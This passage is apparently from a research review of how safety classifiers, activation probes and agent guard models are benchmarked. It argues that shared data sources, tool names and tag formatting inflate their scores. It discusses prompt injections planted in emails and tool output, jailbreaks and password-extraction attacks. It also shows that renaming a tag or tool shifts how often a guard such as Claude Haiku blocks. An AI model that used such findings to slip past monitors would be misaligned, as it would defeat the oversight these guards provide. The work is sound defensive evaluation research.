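| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version did best on the test that matched its training data. A developer who switched training data from Aegis 2.0 to WildGuardMix would gain 6.0 points on WildGuardTest but lose 1.1 on real users' prompts in ToxicChat. If ToxicChat represents the target text, the WildGuardTest result overstates the benefit of switching by 7.1 points.

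A generator's style does not account for all of this. The advantage of matching data was 6.0 points on WildGuardTest, 5.7 on Aegis 2.0 and 13.3 on ToxicChat, where real users wrote the prompts. Datasets also differ in their definitions of harm, their topics and their share of harmful prompts, and training on matching data helps with all of these. The version trained on Aegis 2.0 reached 82.9 on WildGuardTest without any of WildGuard's data, so much of a high score there reflects an ability that a model can learn from other data.

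The remaining possibility is that WildGuard really is better at detecting jailbreaks, which is plausible because real users invented the tactics in its training data. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) notes that WildGuardMix has more adversarial prompts than Aegis 2.0, but found that guard models that reason before answering performed about equally well across several benchmarks after training on either. On WildGuardTest, however, two such models listed by Islam and colleagues, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, did differ. The one trained on WildGuardMix scored 88.2 and the other 83.4.

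The original paper has no adequate test of jailbreaks that people wrote. Of ToxicChat's 2,853 prompts, 91 are adversarial, and the paper reports no separate score for them. The other public prompt tests contain no adversarial prompts. WildGuard's 8.4-point gain from synthetic adversarial data could therefore reflect skill that carries over to real attacks, familiarity with WildTeaming's phrasing, or both. I think a mixture is more likely than either alone, but the paper's results don't show how much each contributed.

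### Later guard models on the same test

Newer guard models have reused WildGuard's data and then reported scores on its test. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) took some of its training prompts from WildGuardTrain and used WildGuard as one of the models that checked its labels. Yin and colleagues removed training prompts that also appeared in the test, but the remaining prompts still share its style. BingoGuard scored 88.9 on WildGuardTest's prompts, the same as WildGuard, and 80.1 on its responses, compared with WildGuard's 75.4. Yin and colleagues cite the response result as evidence that their model generalizes to other safety policies. That evidence is weaker than a result on an unrelated test would be, although BingoGuard's training responses came from its own generators.

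Islam and colleagues list three more families, GuardReasoner, CoLaGuard and LatentGuard, whose training data include WildGuardMix. Their scores on WildGuardTest's prompts range from 87.5 to 89.4. When Rao and colleagues trained six base models on WildGuardTrain, the scores ranged from 88.2 to 89.5. Similar training data could explain why these scores are so close, but so could a ceiling set by ambiguous prompts, since the human annotators agreed only moderately.

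Qwen3Guard also scored 88.9, and its report does not name WildGuardMix among its sources. Its developers trained it on more than 1.19 million examples, some of them synthetic. They used a similar method, dividing a safety policy into fine categories, having language models write prompts for each, and pairing unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form. So a guard model may be able to match WildGuard on WildGuard's own test without training on its data, though perhaps it still needs text that resembles that data. A high score also doesn't guarantee accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones.

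Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the test is the same. Yin and colleagues report a score of 88.1 for Google's ShieldGemma on WildGuardTest's prompts, whereas the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports about 54 for two versions of it. Differences in model size, instructions or thresholds may explain the gap.

Researchers can also easily overlook that two datasets share an origin. Islam and colleagues tested their WildGuardMix version on WildJailbreak, where it reached an F1 of 97.9, and described this as an out-of-domain evaluation. WildTeaming produced the adversarial prompts in both datasets, despite their different names.

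*ExpGuard* (2026) also trains and tests a guard model on data from the same process, using new data for specialized fields. Removing the specialized training data lowered the model's prompt score on ExpGuard's own test from 93.3 to 85.3, but lowered its scores on public benchmarks only slightly. Some of the difference between these drops probably reflects real knowledge of those fields, which the public benchmarks seldom require. Removing the human-written data instead lowered the response score on public benchmarks from 78.5 to 73.9.

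Researchers now also use WildGuard's prompts to grade chat models. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) uses 754 of them to test whether a model refuses harmful requests and 971 to test whether it refuses harmless ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) takes safety training data from WildGuardMix and holds out 500 of its prompts for a test. Translating and rewording those 500 produces more than 300,000 harmful variants in 44 languages. The paper also tests models on prompts from HarmBench, which supplied none of the training data.

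## Malicious-prompt detectors that learn which dataset a prompt came from

WildGuard's training and test prompts came from one process. Developers who build detectors for attacks on AI systems often pool many public datasets instead, shuffle the prompts and set some aside as a test. A detector can score well on this test by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from, because the test contains prompts from every dataset the detector trained on. Pooling seems to make the test fairer because no single writer dominates the mixture, but it doesn't prevent this problem.

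*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much this can raise a score. Fomin pooled 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts are direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret such as a password, or prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in an email or other document so that an AI system reading it obeys the instruction instead of the user. Fomin trained probes on the activations of four open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba to separate malicious prompts from safe ones.

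### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Researchers usually test such a probe with five-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has served as the test set. Every part contains prompts from each dataset, so the probe is always tested on prompts from datasets it also trained on.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing changes only how the researcher divides the prompts. The researcher removes one dataset, such as a collection of Enron emails, trains a new probe on all the others, and tests it on the removed dataset. The researcher repeats this for each dataset, so every prompt gets a score from a probe that never trained on anything from the same source. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, so a full test took 17 rounds. The method was already standard in research on how well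 models handle unfamiliar data, but researchers working on malicious-prompt detectors had not adopted it.

The probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was held out of training. The share of pairs in which it ranked a safe prompt above a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. This gap was 8.4 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for Gemma 3 27B and 15.4 and 16.5 for two small Qwen models. Fomin picked the layer of each model that did best on held-out datasets, so the true gaps may be slightly larger.

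Six of the datasets have official test splits, but these did not reveal the problem either: the Llama probe's AUC on them was 0.997. The table compares the probe's accuracy on each split when it was trained on the rest of that dataset with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. The two columns use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Malicious (%) | Accuracy on its test split (%) | Accuracy with dataset held out (%) | Gap (points) |
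|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only safe ones. In those eleven, anything that identifies the dataset also identifies the label. For example, Enron's emails are all safe, while those in LLMail, a dataset from a hacking challenge, are all malicious. BIPIA, which also includes emails, is 95% malicious. When Fomin left Enron out of training, the remaining emails came mainly from attack datasets. This may be why the probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of Enron's emails, the highest rate for any of the five safe datasets.

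The remaining six datasets mix malicious and safe prompts, so identifying the dataset is not enough to classify a prompt. Fomin reports an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points on five of them, excluding BIPIA because it is almost entirely malicious. Including BIPIA raises the average to 41.1 points. This higher figure cannot describe the main probe, which classified 63.1% of BIPIA correctly and so lost at most 36.9 points there. The appendix apparently used another version. The 12.5-point figure is plausible because the four mixed datasets in the table have an average gap of 11.8 points. Single-label datasets are therefore not the only cause of the gap.

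### Other reasons for the gap

A detector that used no shortcuts would also do worse on a dataset it had never trained on. For example, Mosscap supplies all of the study's password-extraction attacks, so leaving it out removes every example of that attack from training. When Fomin left out the two datasets of direct harmful requests one at a time, accuracy on such requests was 71.1%. It was 44.6% when both were left out. Some of the difference may be due to the style the two datasets share, but much of it could be due to the lack of any training examples of direct harmful requests.

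The datasets also use different labeling rules. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), a review by the security company HiddenLayer, explains that a "benign" prompt in Jayavibhav is one without an injection, even if it might provoke toxic output. In Fomin's pool, however, a plain request for harmful content counts as malicious when it comes from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A detector can satisfy both rules only by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. This conflict may partly explain why Jayavibhav has the largest gap in the table.

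Mosscap has a different label problem. Fomin counts every prompt in it as malicious, but HiddenLayer found that it mixes malicious and harmless prompts without labels, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also lists it as unlabeled. Some of the probe's apparent misses may therefore be harmless prompts that it classified correctly. But the probe flags 99.5% of the Mosscap prompts in the test split, and if a substantial share of those are harmless, it must be reacting to something other than the attack.

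Detectors may be recognizing the dataset by text that Fomin added. Every Mosscap prompt comes with the same system prompt, which gives the model a secret password and tells it never to reveal it. LLMail's emails all have the same layout of subject and body. This added text reproduces the setting of the original attacks, but it also marks the source. It could also mislead text-based detectors. Three released detectors, Meta's PromptGuard 2 and models from ProtectAI and Deepset, each flagged 100% of Mosscap, possibly because of the password instruction.

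A pooled AUC ranks all the prompts together, but under leave-one-dataset-out testing their scores came from 17 different probes. A score of 0.3 may be high for one probe and low for another, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. These differences in scale may account for part of the 8.4-point gap. A later study, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), avoids part of this problem by ranking each dataset's malicious prompts against one fixed pool of safe prompts.

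*Beyond AUROC* (2026) set the thresholds of jailbreak detectors to flag 5% of the safe prompts in Dolly, a dataset of human-written instructions. On prompts from real users, the detectors exceeded that rate in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) uses a single threshold for all 16 of its benchmarks, so that none benefits from a threshold tuned to it, and treats leave-one-dataset-out testing as one of ten checks.

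### Features that depend on a single dataset

Fomin next tested whether a simple classifier could identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, using the model's activations. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing, when it used the output of a sparse autoencoder. This tool rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one concept. On ordinary activations, the classifier was right 89.1% of the time.

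Such accuracy is unsurprising, since anyone could tell an Enron email from an attempt to steal a password. To find out which of a probe's features depend on a particular dataset, Fomin defined a measure called retention:

r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the weight that a probe trained on all the datasets gives to feature j, and w_j^(−i) is the weight after retraining without dataset i. The retention is the smallest of these ratios.

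Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 without Enron, 1.8 without Mosscap and 0.06 without Jayavibhav. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.03, and the retention is the lowest of these, 0.03. Nearly all of the feature's weight depended on Jayavibhav. Fomin found a real feature that behaved this way. A negative retention means that the feature counted toward the opposite label after one of the datasets was removed.

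Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. These percentages depend on the chosen cutoff. On Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 14% and one of 0.7 gives 56%.

The measure also can't distinguish a shortcut from useful knowledge that can be learned from only one dataset. A feature that detects requests for a secret password is useful, but it would count as a shortcut because it would lose most of its weight without Mosscap. This problem could affect many of Llama's 14 shortcuts, since 11 of them depended on Mosscap, LLMail or Yanismiraoui, three datasets in which every prompt counts as malicious.

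Removing all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information, and does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. The shortcuts also belong to a probe trained on the sparse features, and that probe did worse on held-out datasets than the main probe (0.838 compared with 0.912).

Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. The table shows how each changed average accuracy on held-out datasets.

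| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and safe prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
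| Setting the shortcut features to zero (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

Deleting directions was the most informative of these remedies. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the targeted ones must have carried information about attacks as well as the source. Deleting the targeted directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks planted in the output of software tools. When a kind of attack occurs in only one dataset, removing signs of that dataset is likely to remove signs of the attack too.

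### One safe dataset and one malicious dataset

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a simpler setup in *False Sense of Security*. They trained each probe on one malicious dataset and one safe one, with at most 500 prompts from each, so a prompt's label also identified its dataset. Accuracy on a held-out fifth of the prompts was above 98% for every pair of datasets.

The probes missed most harmful requests when tested on unfamiliar datasets. Their safe training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of instructions, and their malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Across seven models, they caught between 0.4% and 43.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and between 0% and 30.5% of those in HarmBench. They also correctly classified 79% to 95% of Dolly's prompts as safe, so they tended to label unfamiliar prompts safe whether or not they were harmful.

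Training on more varied datasets appears to help a great deal. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 varied datasets, caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when the tested dataset was left out of training. On the same Llama 3.1 8B model, the probes that Wang and colleagues trained on one pair of datasets caught at most 41.7% and 29.0%. The two studies differ in other ways, but Fomin's probe is much closer to what a developer would use.

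The form of the prompts may explain why the narrow probes did badly. Alpaca consists of instructions and ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench is mostly commands to write or do something harmful. A probe that learned to treat commands as safe and questions as malicious would pass the first test and miss most of AdvBench. Consistent with this, probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught at most 15.2% of AdvBench, while those trained on BeaverTailsEval caught 12.1% to 43.4%.

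These figures all depend on a fixed threshold, and Wang and colleagues report no AUC for the unfamiliar datasets. A probe may score harmful prompts higher than safe ones but still place both on the safe side of the threshold. In David and Fomin's later study, a Llama probe not trained on HarmBench reached an AUC of about 0.81 on it, which is far from perfect but much better than the near-total failure that a fixed threshold can suggest.

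Wang and colleagues also trained Naive Bayes classifiers on n-grams (single words and short word sequences). Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and exceeded 95% for most pairs of datasets, nearly matching the probes. The method resembles a hypothesis-only baseline. But some of the words are legitimate evidence of harm, as with Wu and Wei's word-based classifier, and the probes may not have used the same words.

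Comparing layers gives a hint about what the probes did use. On the first layer, where a model has done very little processing, probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on familiar datasets and caught 23% to 33% of AdvBench prompts. On the last layer, they were right more than 99% of the time on familiar datasets and caught 34% to 43% of AdvBench prompts. Later processing therefore added a little information that carried over to AdvBench.

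### Harmless prompts in the form of harmful ones

To test more directly what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each malicious prompt with harmless ones while keeping its grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions, changing their sentence structure as well. The table gives accuracy in percent for probes trained with Alpaca as the safe class. The correct label is "malicious" for the originals and "safe" for both harmless versions.

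| Model | Malicious dataset | Original | Harmless, same form | Harmless, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

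In the first row, a Gemma probe wrongly flagged about three quarters of the harmless prompts when they kept AdvBench's form, but only 17% after paraphrasing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned the phrasing typical of malicious instructions instead of what makes them harmful.

The study also found that the probes used vocabulary as a cue. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include "How to kill a Python process". The study had no matched set of similar questions without alarming words, so some of these false alarms may have come from the form of the questions.

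The middle column is good evidence that form or leftover wording can trigger the probes, if the edited prompts are harmless. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, such as "book" for "bomb", which could produce strange sentences that still hint at the original. The paper reports no human check of the edits.

Wang and colleagues also asked the same three models directly whether prompts were malicious. The models flagged at least 96.5% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench and passed at least 99.8% of those in Alpaca and Dolly, so they can evidently detect harm that the probes miss. But they do not report the models' answers on the edited prompts, which would have shown whether the models classified those prompts as safe.

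The last column is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues paraphrased the harmless versions but not the harmful originals. A probe that still flagged paraphrased harmful prompts would be using their content. If it classified them as safe too, it would be treating GPT-4o's paraphrases as safe, and the recovery in the table would not be evidence that it detects harmful content. A placebo-controlled edit, which rewrites a prompt without changing the feature under study, addresses the same problem.

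The paraphrase result may also reflect a stylistic match, though this remains a hypothesis. *PromptShield* (2025) notes that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated Alpaca's text, while people wrote Dolly. In the paraphrase experiment, then, one OpenAI model wrote the safe class and another wrote the paraphrases. The probes may have classified the paraphrases as safe because they had learned to associate the style of a language model with safe text.

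Wang and colleagues also tested the edited prompts that were not paraphrased on probes trained with Dolly as the safe class. If GPT-4o's wording resembled Alpaca's, these prompts should have passed as safe more often with Alpaca than with Dolly, but they passed slightly less often in 11 of 12 comparisons. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis because the edits changed only a few words, which limited how much of GPT-4o's style they could introduce. Full paraphrases could behave differently, and the paper gives no result for them with Dolly.

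If probes trained with Alpaca learned to treat model-written commands as safe, they should do especially badly on AdvBench, most of which a language model wrote. When Wang and colleagues tested such probes on datasets not used in training, the probes did better on AdvBench than on HarmBench in 13 of 14 comparisons. This is at most weak evidence that the probes didn't learn to treat model-written commands as safe, because the two datasets also differ in topic and difficulty.

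### Changing the examples or the question

Fomin's remedies mostly reweighted the existing prompts or altered the activations. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, had more success by changing the training examples. Their probes are meant to detect when an AI agent that reads emails, files and other material has just read an injection. In the usual test, the safe examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test.

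Kale and Vishwanath then added two kinds of safe example. A "clean twin" is the same moment in a run without the injection, and a "look-alike" is a harmless notice in the injection's formatting. With the classifier unchanged, adding this data cut the median false alarm rate over six models from 59% to 17% on clean twins and from 95% to 11% on look-alikes. The new data also included attacks without the special formatting, and the probes still caught 96% of those.

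The improvement only partly carried over to applications that were missing from training. False alarms stayed low, at 6% on clean twins and 10% on look-alikes. But at the default threshold, the probes caught only 58% of the unformatted attacks, down from 89% before the change. They still ranked these attacks above their clean twins more reliably than standard probes did, so a different threshold could recover some of the loss.

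David and Fomin kept the same training examples but added a short instruction after each user prompt asking the model to classify the input, so the probe read the model's activations during that task. Across 13 datasets and three models, this raised average AUC on held-out datasets by up to about 4 points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", whereas adding an unrelated fact did little on Llama. The "A" and "B" version contains no words associated with attacks, so such words cannot explain its benefit. David and Fomin do not claim that the resulting probe detects harmfulness itself.

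### How much can be attributed to generators

A probe can recognize a dataset by its topics, format, labeling rules or writer. Fomin's paper does not list who wrote each dataset's prompts, but other descriptions show who did for seven of the 17 datasets. The table gives the main probe's accuracy on each dataset when it was held out.

| Who wrote the prompts | Datasets, with accuracy when held out (%) |
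|---|---|
| Language models | AdvBench 90.8, WildJailbreak 78.6 |
| People | Dolly 99.6, Enron 82.6, Mosscap 79.4, LLMail 71.4 |
| Both | 10k Prompts 92.4 |
| Not settled | InjecAgent 98.9, OpenOrca 98.0, SafeGuard 96.7, SoftAge 95.1, Qualifire 77.8, Deepset 77.7, Jayavibhav 69.1, BIPIA 63.1, Yanismiraoui 55.8, HarmBench 42.8 |

Mosscap's prompts come from a game that the security company Lakera made for visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference (Lakera, *DEFCON Welcomes Mosscap*). *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the public contest that produced LLMail's prompts. Players in either the game or the contest could have had help from a chatbot. An announcement on Hugging Face describes 10k Prompts as a mixture of human and synthetic text.

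AdvBench is partly synthetic, which is easy to miss. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the researchers wrote 50 harmful instructions themselves, then repeatedly gave five of them to an uncensored language model and asked for ten more. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes its benchmark as not relying on synthetic prompts, but AdvBench is one of the benchmark's three training sources.

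The four datasets in the second row supply 38% of the prompts in Fomin's study, while the two in the first row supply less than 3%. Two of the four largest gaps between test splits and held-out datasets, 20.1 points on Mosscap and 16.6 on Enron, occurred on text that people wrote. A detector can therefore lose a lot of accuracy on an unfamiliar source even when no generator's style is involved. It isn't settled who or what wrote half of the prompts, so the generators' share can't be estimated reliably and could be small.

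Leave-one-dataset-out testing can also miss a generator's style. If one generator wrote two of the datasets, removing either one leaves the same style in the training data through the other, so the score stays high. Fomin similarly warns that the method understates the gap when datasets share a methodology. To detect this, a researcher would have to remove everything a generator wrote at once. For ten of these datasets, the researcher would first have to find out who or what wrote them.

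## Agent-safety benchmarks built from generated records

It is often unclear who wrote the prompts used to train malicious-prompt detectors. The authorship of AI agent records is clearer, because language models write most of the text in them, often including the results of the agent's own actions. Two studies from 2026 seem to give conflicting evidence on how far to trust safety scores on such records. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, found that crude cues such as a tool's name predict many of the labels in a benchmark. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, trained a small model on 2,000 generated records and found that its score also improved on another group's benchmark.

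### What an agent record contains

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account or a payment system. Its record starts with the user's request and then repeats a cycle in which the agent writes out its reasoning, calls a tool and receives the result. Yuan, He and colleagues (2024), in *R-Judge*, write the whole record as

R = (u, [(t, a, f)₁, …, (t, a, f)ₙ])

where u is the request, and t, a and f are the agent's thought, its action and the tool's feedback in each of n turns. Some guard models judge the finished record. Others judge each tool call before it runs, which leaves time to stop a harmful one.

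Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, built TS-Bench to test guards that check each call. They took tasks from published agent tests and had GPT-4o carry them out with simulated tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model added records for some of the tests. The researchers then split the records into steps and labeled each one safe, unsafe or controversial. Demirkiran and Ernstberger audited two parts of the result:

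- AgentDojo-Traj has 1,220 steps. The users' requests are harmless, but the agent may read text in which an attacker has planted instructions.
- AgentHarm-Traj has 731 steps. Here the danger comes from the user's request.

The audit uses strict scoring, which counts controversial steps as unsafe.

Li and colleagues generated even more of each record. Their planner receives a type of risk and a set of tools, and outlines a task, its steps and the point where the danger appears. A Qwen3 model then writes the user's request, the tool calls, the tools' results and the agent's replies, so no tool runs. The pipeline makes a safe and an unsafe version from the same outline, so the topic should not reveal the label. After automatic filtering, five reviewers from the team checked all 1,000 records in the benchmark and changed five of the safe/unsafe labels.

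A deployed agent is a language model, so its thoughts and tool calls are model-written in real use too. Generated records are more likely to be unrealistic in the parts that users, attackers and software would normally supply. Three raters gave ATBench records an average realism score of 4.09 out of 5, and users' requests scored lowest. Li and colleagues suggest that a language model playing the user tends to put all the background into one request, whereas real users write less or spread it over several messages.

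### Predicting labels from tool names

Demirkiran and Ernstberger's audit has three levels:

1. Does a cue predict the benchmark's labels?
2. Do guard models block more often when the cue is present?
3. Does editing only the cue change a guard's decision?

A positive answer at one level is a reason to test the next, but doesn't settle it.

At the first level, they built a classifier for AgentDojo-Traj that uses only the tool's name. It predicts the label that tool usually had in the training data, or the most common label overall if the tool is unfamiliar. Its F1 was 90.1 in five-fold cross-validation, with all steps from one interaction kept in the same fold. TS-Guard, the guard model that Mou and colleagues trained, scored 86.2 on these steps, and GPT-4o scored 56.6. The comparison is unfair to both, because the lookup learned from AgentDojo's labels and TS-Guard's training data contained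 none of them. Still, the lookup's score shows that doing well on this dataset requires very little understanding of harm.

Mou and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the tools into those for the user's task and those for the attacker's. They then labeled a call unsafe if it served the attacker's task and changed something, for example by sending an email. As a result, 40 of the 51 tool names always have the same label.

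AgentDojo covers banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger left one of these domains out of training and tested on it, much as in leave-one-dataset-out testing, the lookup's F1 fell to 49.5. The table shows where it failed.

| Tool name | Steps | Unsafe steps flagged | Safe steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also in another domain | 211 | 137 of 143 | 4 of 68 |
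| Only in the held-out domain | 1,009 | 0 of 209 | 800 of 800 |

The lookup flagged nearly every step that used a tool it contained and passed all the others. Most of the drop therefore comes from tools missing from the lookup, which accounted for 83% of the steps. A guard model also receives the tool's description, its arguments and the user's request, so this drop can't be used to estimate how much a guard model's score would fall in a new domain.

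A second cue is more closely related to danger. AgentDojo's attacks put the planted text between two tags labeled "INFORMATION". All 352 unsafe steps come after such a tag, but so do 321 of the 868 safe ones. Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote a rule that flags a step if the tag is present and the tool's name starts with one of 11 verbs, such as "send" or "delete". Its F1 was 80.2, higher than that of any of the seven models that Mou and colleagues compared with TS-Guard. They wrote the rule after looking at the data, which gives it an advantage. The rule is also partly sensible, because an agent that sends something just after reading planted instructions deserves suspicion. But its reliance on the tag's exact spelling would not carry over to real attacks, because a real attacker has no reason to use that tag.

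### Counting steps or counting interactions

On AgentHarm-Traj, 72% of the steps are unsafe under strict scoring, so a guard that labels every step unsafe has an F1 of 83.6. Four of the seven models that Mou and colleagues compared with TS-Guard scored lower.

The share of unsafe steps is high partly because harmful interactions are longer. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.29 steps and the 125 harmless ones average 1.65, so harmful interactions carry more weight in a score that counts steps. Demirkiran and Ernstberger recalculated TS-Guard's results with equal weight for each interaction. They also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe steps flagged and the share of safe steps passed. A guard that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The last column of the table follows from the numbers of harmful and harmless items.

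| What counts equally | TS-Guard, balanced accuracy (%) | TS-Guard, F1 | Calling everything unsafe, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 75.4 | 90.2 | 83.6 |
| Interactions | 77.6 | 71.9 | 53.5 |

TS-Guard's F1 fell by 18.3 points, but the guard did not become worse at telling harmful steps from harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy rose slightly, and its lead over a baseline that always gives the same answer grew from 6.6 points to 18.4. The original F1 was high largely because most steps in that test were unsafe.

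Later work partly avoids this. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a newer guard on both datasets but drops the controversial steps from AgentHarm-Traj. That leaves 210 unsafe and 206 safe steps. A guard that called every step unsafe would score only 67.1 on them.

Under AgentHarm-Traj's strict labels, every step that follows a harmful request counts as unsafe, even a harmless search, and every step that follows a harmless request counts as safe. A guard could therefore get every label right by judging only the request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups of steps with identical tool calls but different labels. TS-Guard's average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.92 for the unsafe steps and 0.41 for the safe ones, and the safe steps did not score higher in any group. TS-Guard therefore seems to use more than the tool's name and arguments, though the wording of the request might explain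 the difference.

### TS-Guard's lead on its own kind of data

The audit left out the part of TS-Bench that most resembles TS-Guard's training data. This part comes from Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten domains. Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard on three of these domains, plus records from another dataset, and tested it on the other seven. Their results for all three tests allow a comparison like the one for WildGuard. "Loose" scoring counts controversial ratings as safe.

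| Test | TS-Guard, strict F1 | Best other model, strict F1 | TS-Guard, loose F1 | GPT-4o, loose F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB-Traj | 94.8 | 63.0 | 77.4 | 51.6 |
| AgentDojo-Traj | 86.2 | 72.3 | 68.3 | 79.1 |
| AgentHarm-Traj | 90.2 | 86.4 | 55.9 | 63.9 |

Under strict scoring, TS-Guard led by 31.7 points on ASB and by 13.9 and 3.8 points on the two tests from other sources. Under loose scoring, it still beat GPT-4o only on ASB. Mou and colleagues searched for test items that closely resembled training items and found almost none, but the two sets can still share a template. ASB has 40 attack tools for each domain, and about half are recognizable as attacks from their names or descriptions. For example, one is called "DestructiveMaintenance" and is described as working "without detection".

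The match may be in labeling rules rather than style. Under strict scoring, ASB also counts calls to harmless-looking attack tools as unsafe, because they carry out an attacker's instruction. A guard trained on ASB has learned this rule, while the other models had to infer it. WildGuard's lead on its own test could have the same explanation.

### Editing the cue and nothing else

For the second level of the audit, Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared how often seven guards blocked safe AgentDojo steps with and without the "INFORMATION" tag. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted to act as a guard, blocked 74.5% of the tagged steps and 0.4% of the others. The gap was between 3.6 and 10.5 percentage points for the other six guards. These gaps don't show that the tag caused the blocking, since tagged records also contain an actual attack.

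The third level tests the cause more directly with paired edits, which change one feature of a test item and should not change its correct label. Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose a set of 64 tagged steps, half safe and half unsafe, before running any guard on the edited versions. One edit renamed the tag to "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT" and kept the text inside it. Another replaced the tool's name with a meaningless code throughout the record but kept its description and arguments. A third combined the two.

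They also included a placebo, which changed only the spacing of the file that holds the record. Haiku can answer differently when it receives the same input twice, and any change in formatting might affect it. The placebo shows how large a change to expect when nothing relevant has changed. For the same reason, they ran every version three times, 960 calls in all, and mixed the versions together so that a drift over time would affect all of them. The measure is

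effect of an edit = average over steps of (share of calls blocked after the edit − share blocked before)

The table gives the results for Haiku.

| Edit | Change in blocking (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Tag renamed | −8.3 | −15.1 to −2.5 |
| Tool renamed | +11.5 | +2.7 to +20.6 |
| Both | −2.6 | −9.0 to +3.0 |
| Placebo | −1.6 | −6.8 to +2.8 |

After subtracting the placebo's effect, renaming the tag lowered blocking by 6.8 points and renaming the tool raised it by 13.0, and both ranges still exclude zero. Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so only its decisions on the 32 safe steps changed. It wrongly blocked 53% of the safe steps in the original wording, 36% with the new tag and 76% with the coded tool names. Its measured accuracy on the same 64 actions was 73.4%, 81.8% and 62.0%, respectively.

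The edits had little effect on two other guards. Under the same procedure, renaming the tag changed blocking by 0.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and renaming the tool changed it by 1.0. A compressed copy of TS-Guard changed its decision on 3 of 64 steps after the tag edit and on 3 of 63 after the tool edit. Luna had the second-largest gap between tagged and untagged steps, 10.5 points, so such a gap does not reliably predict the effect of an edit.

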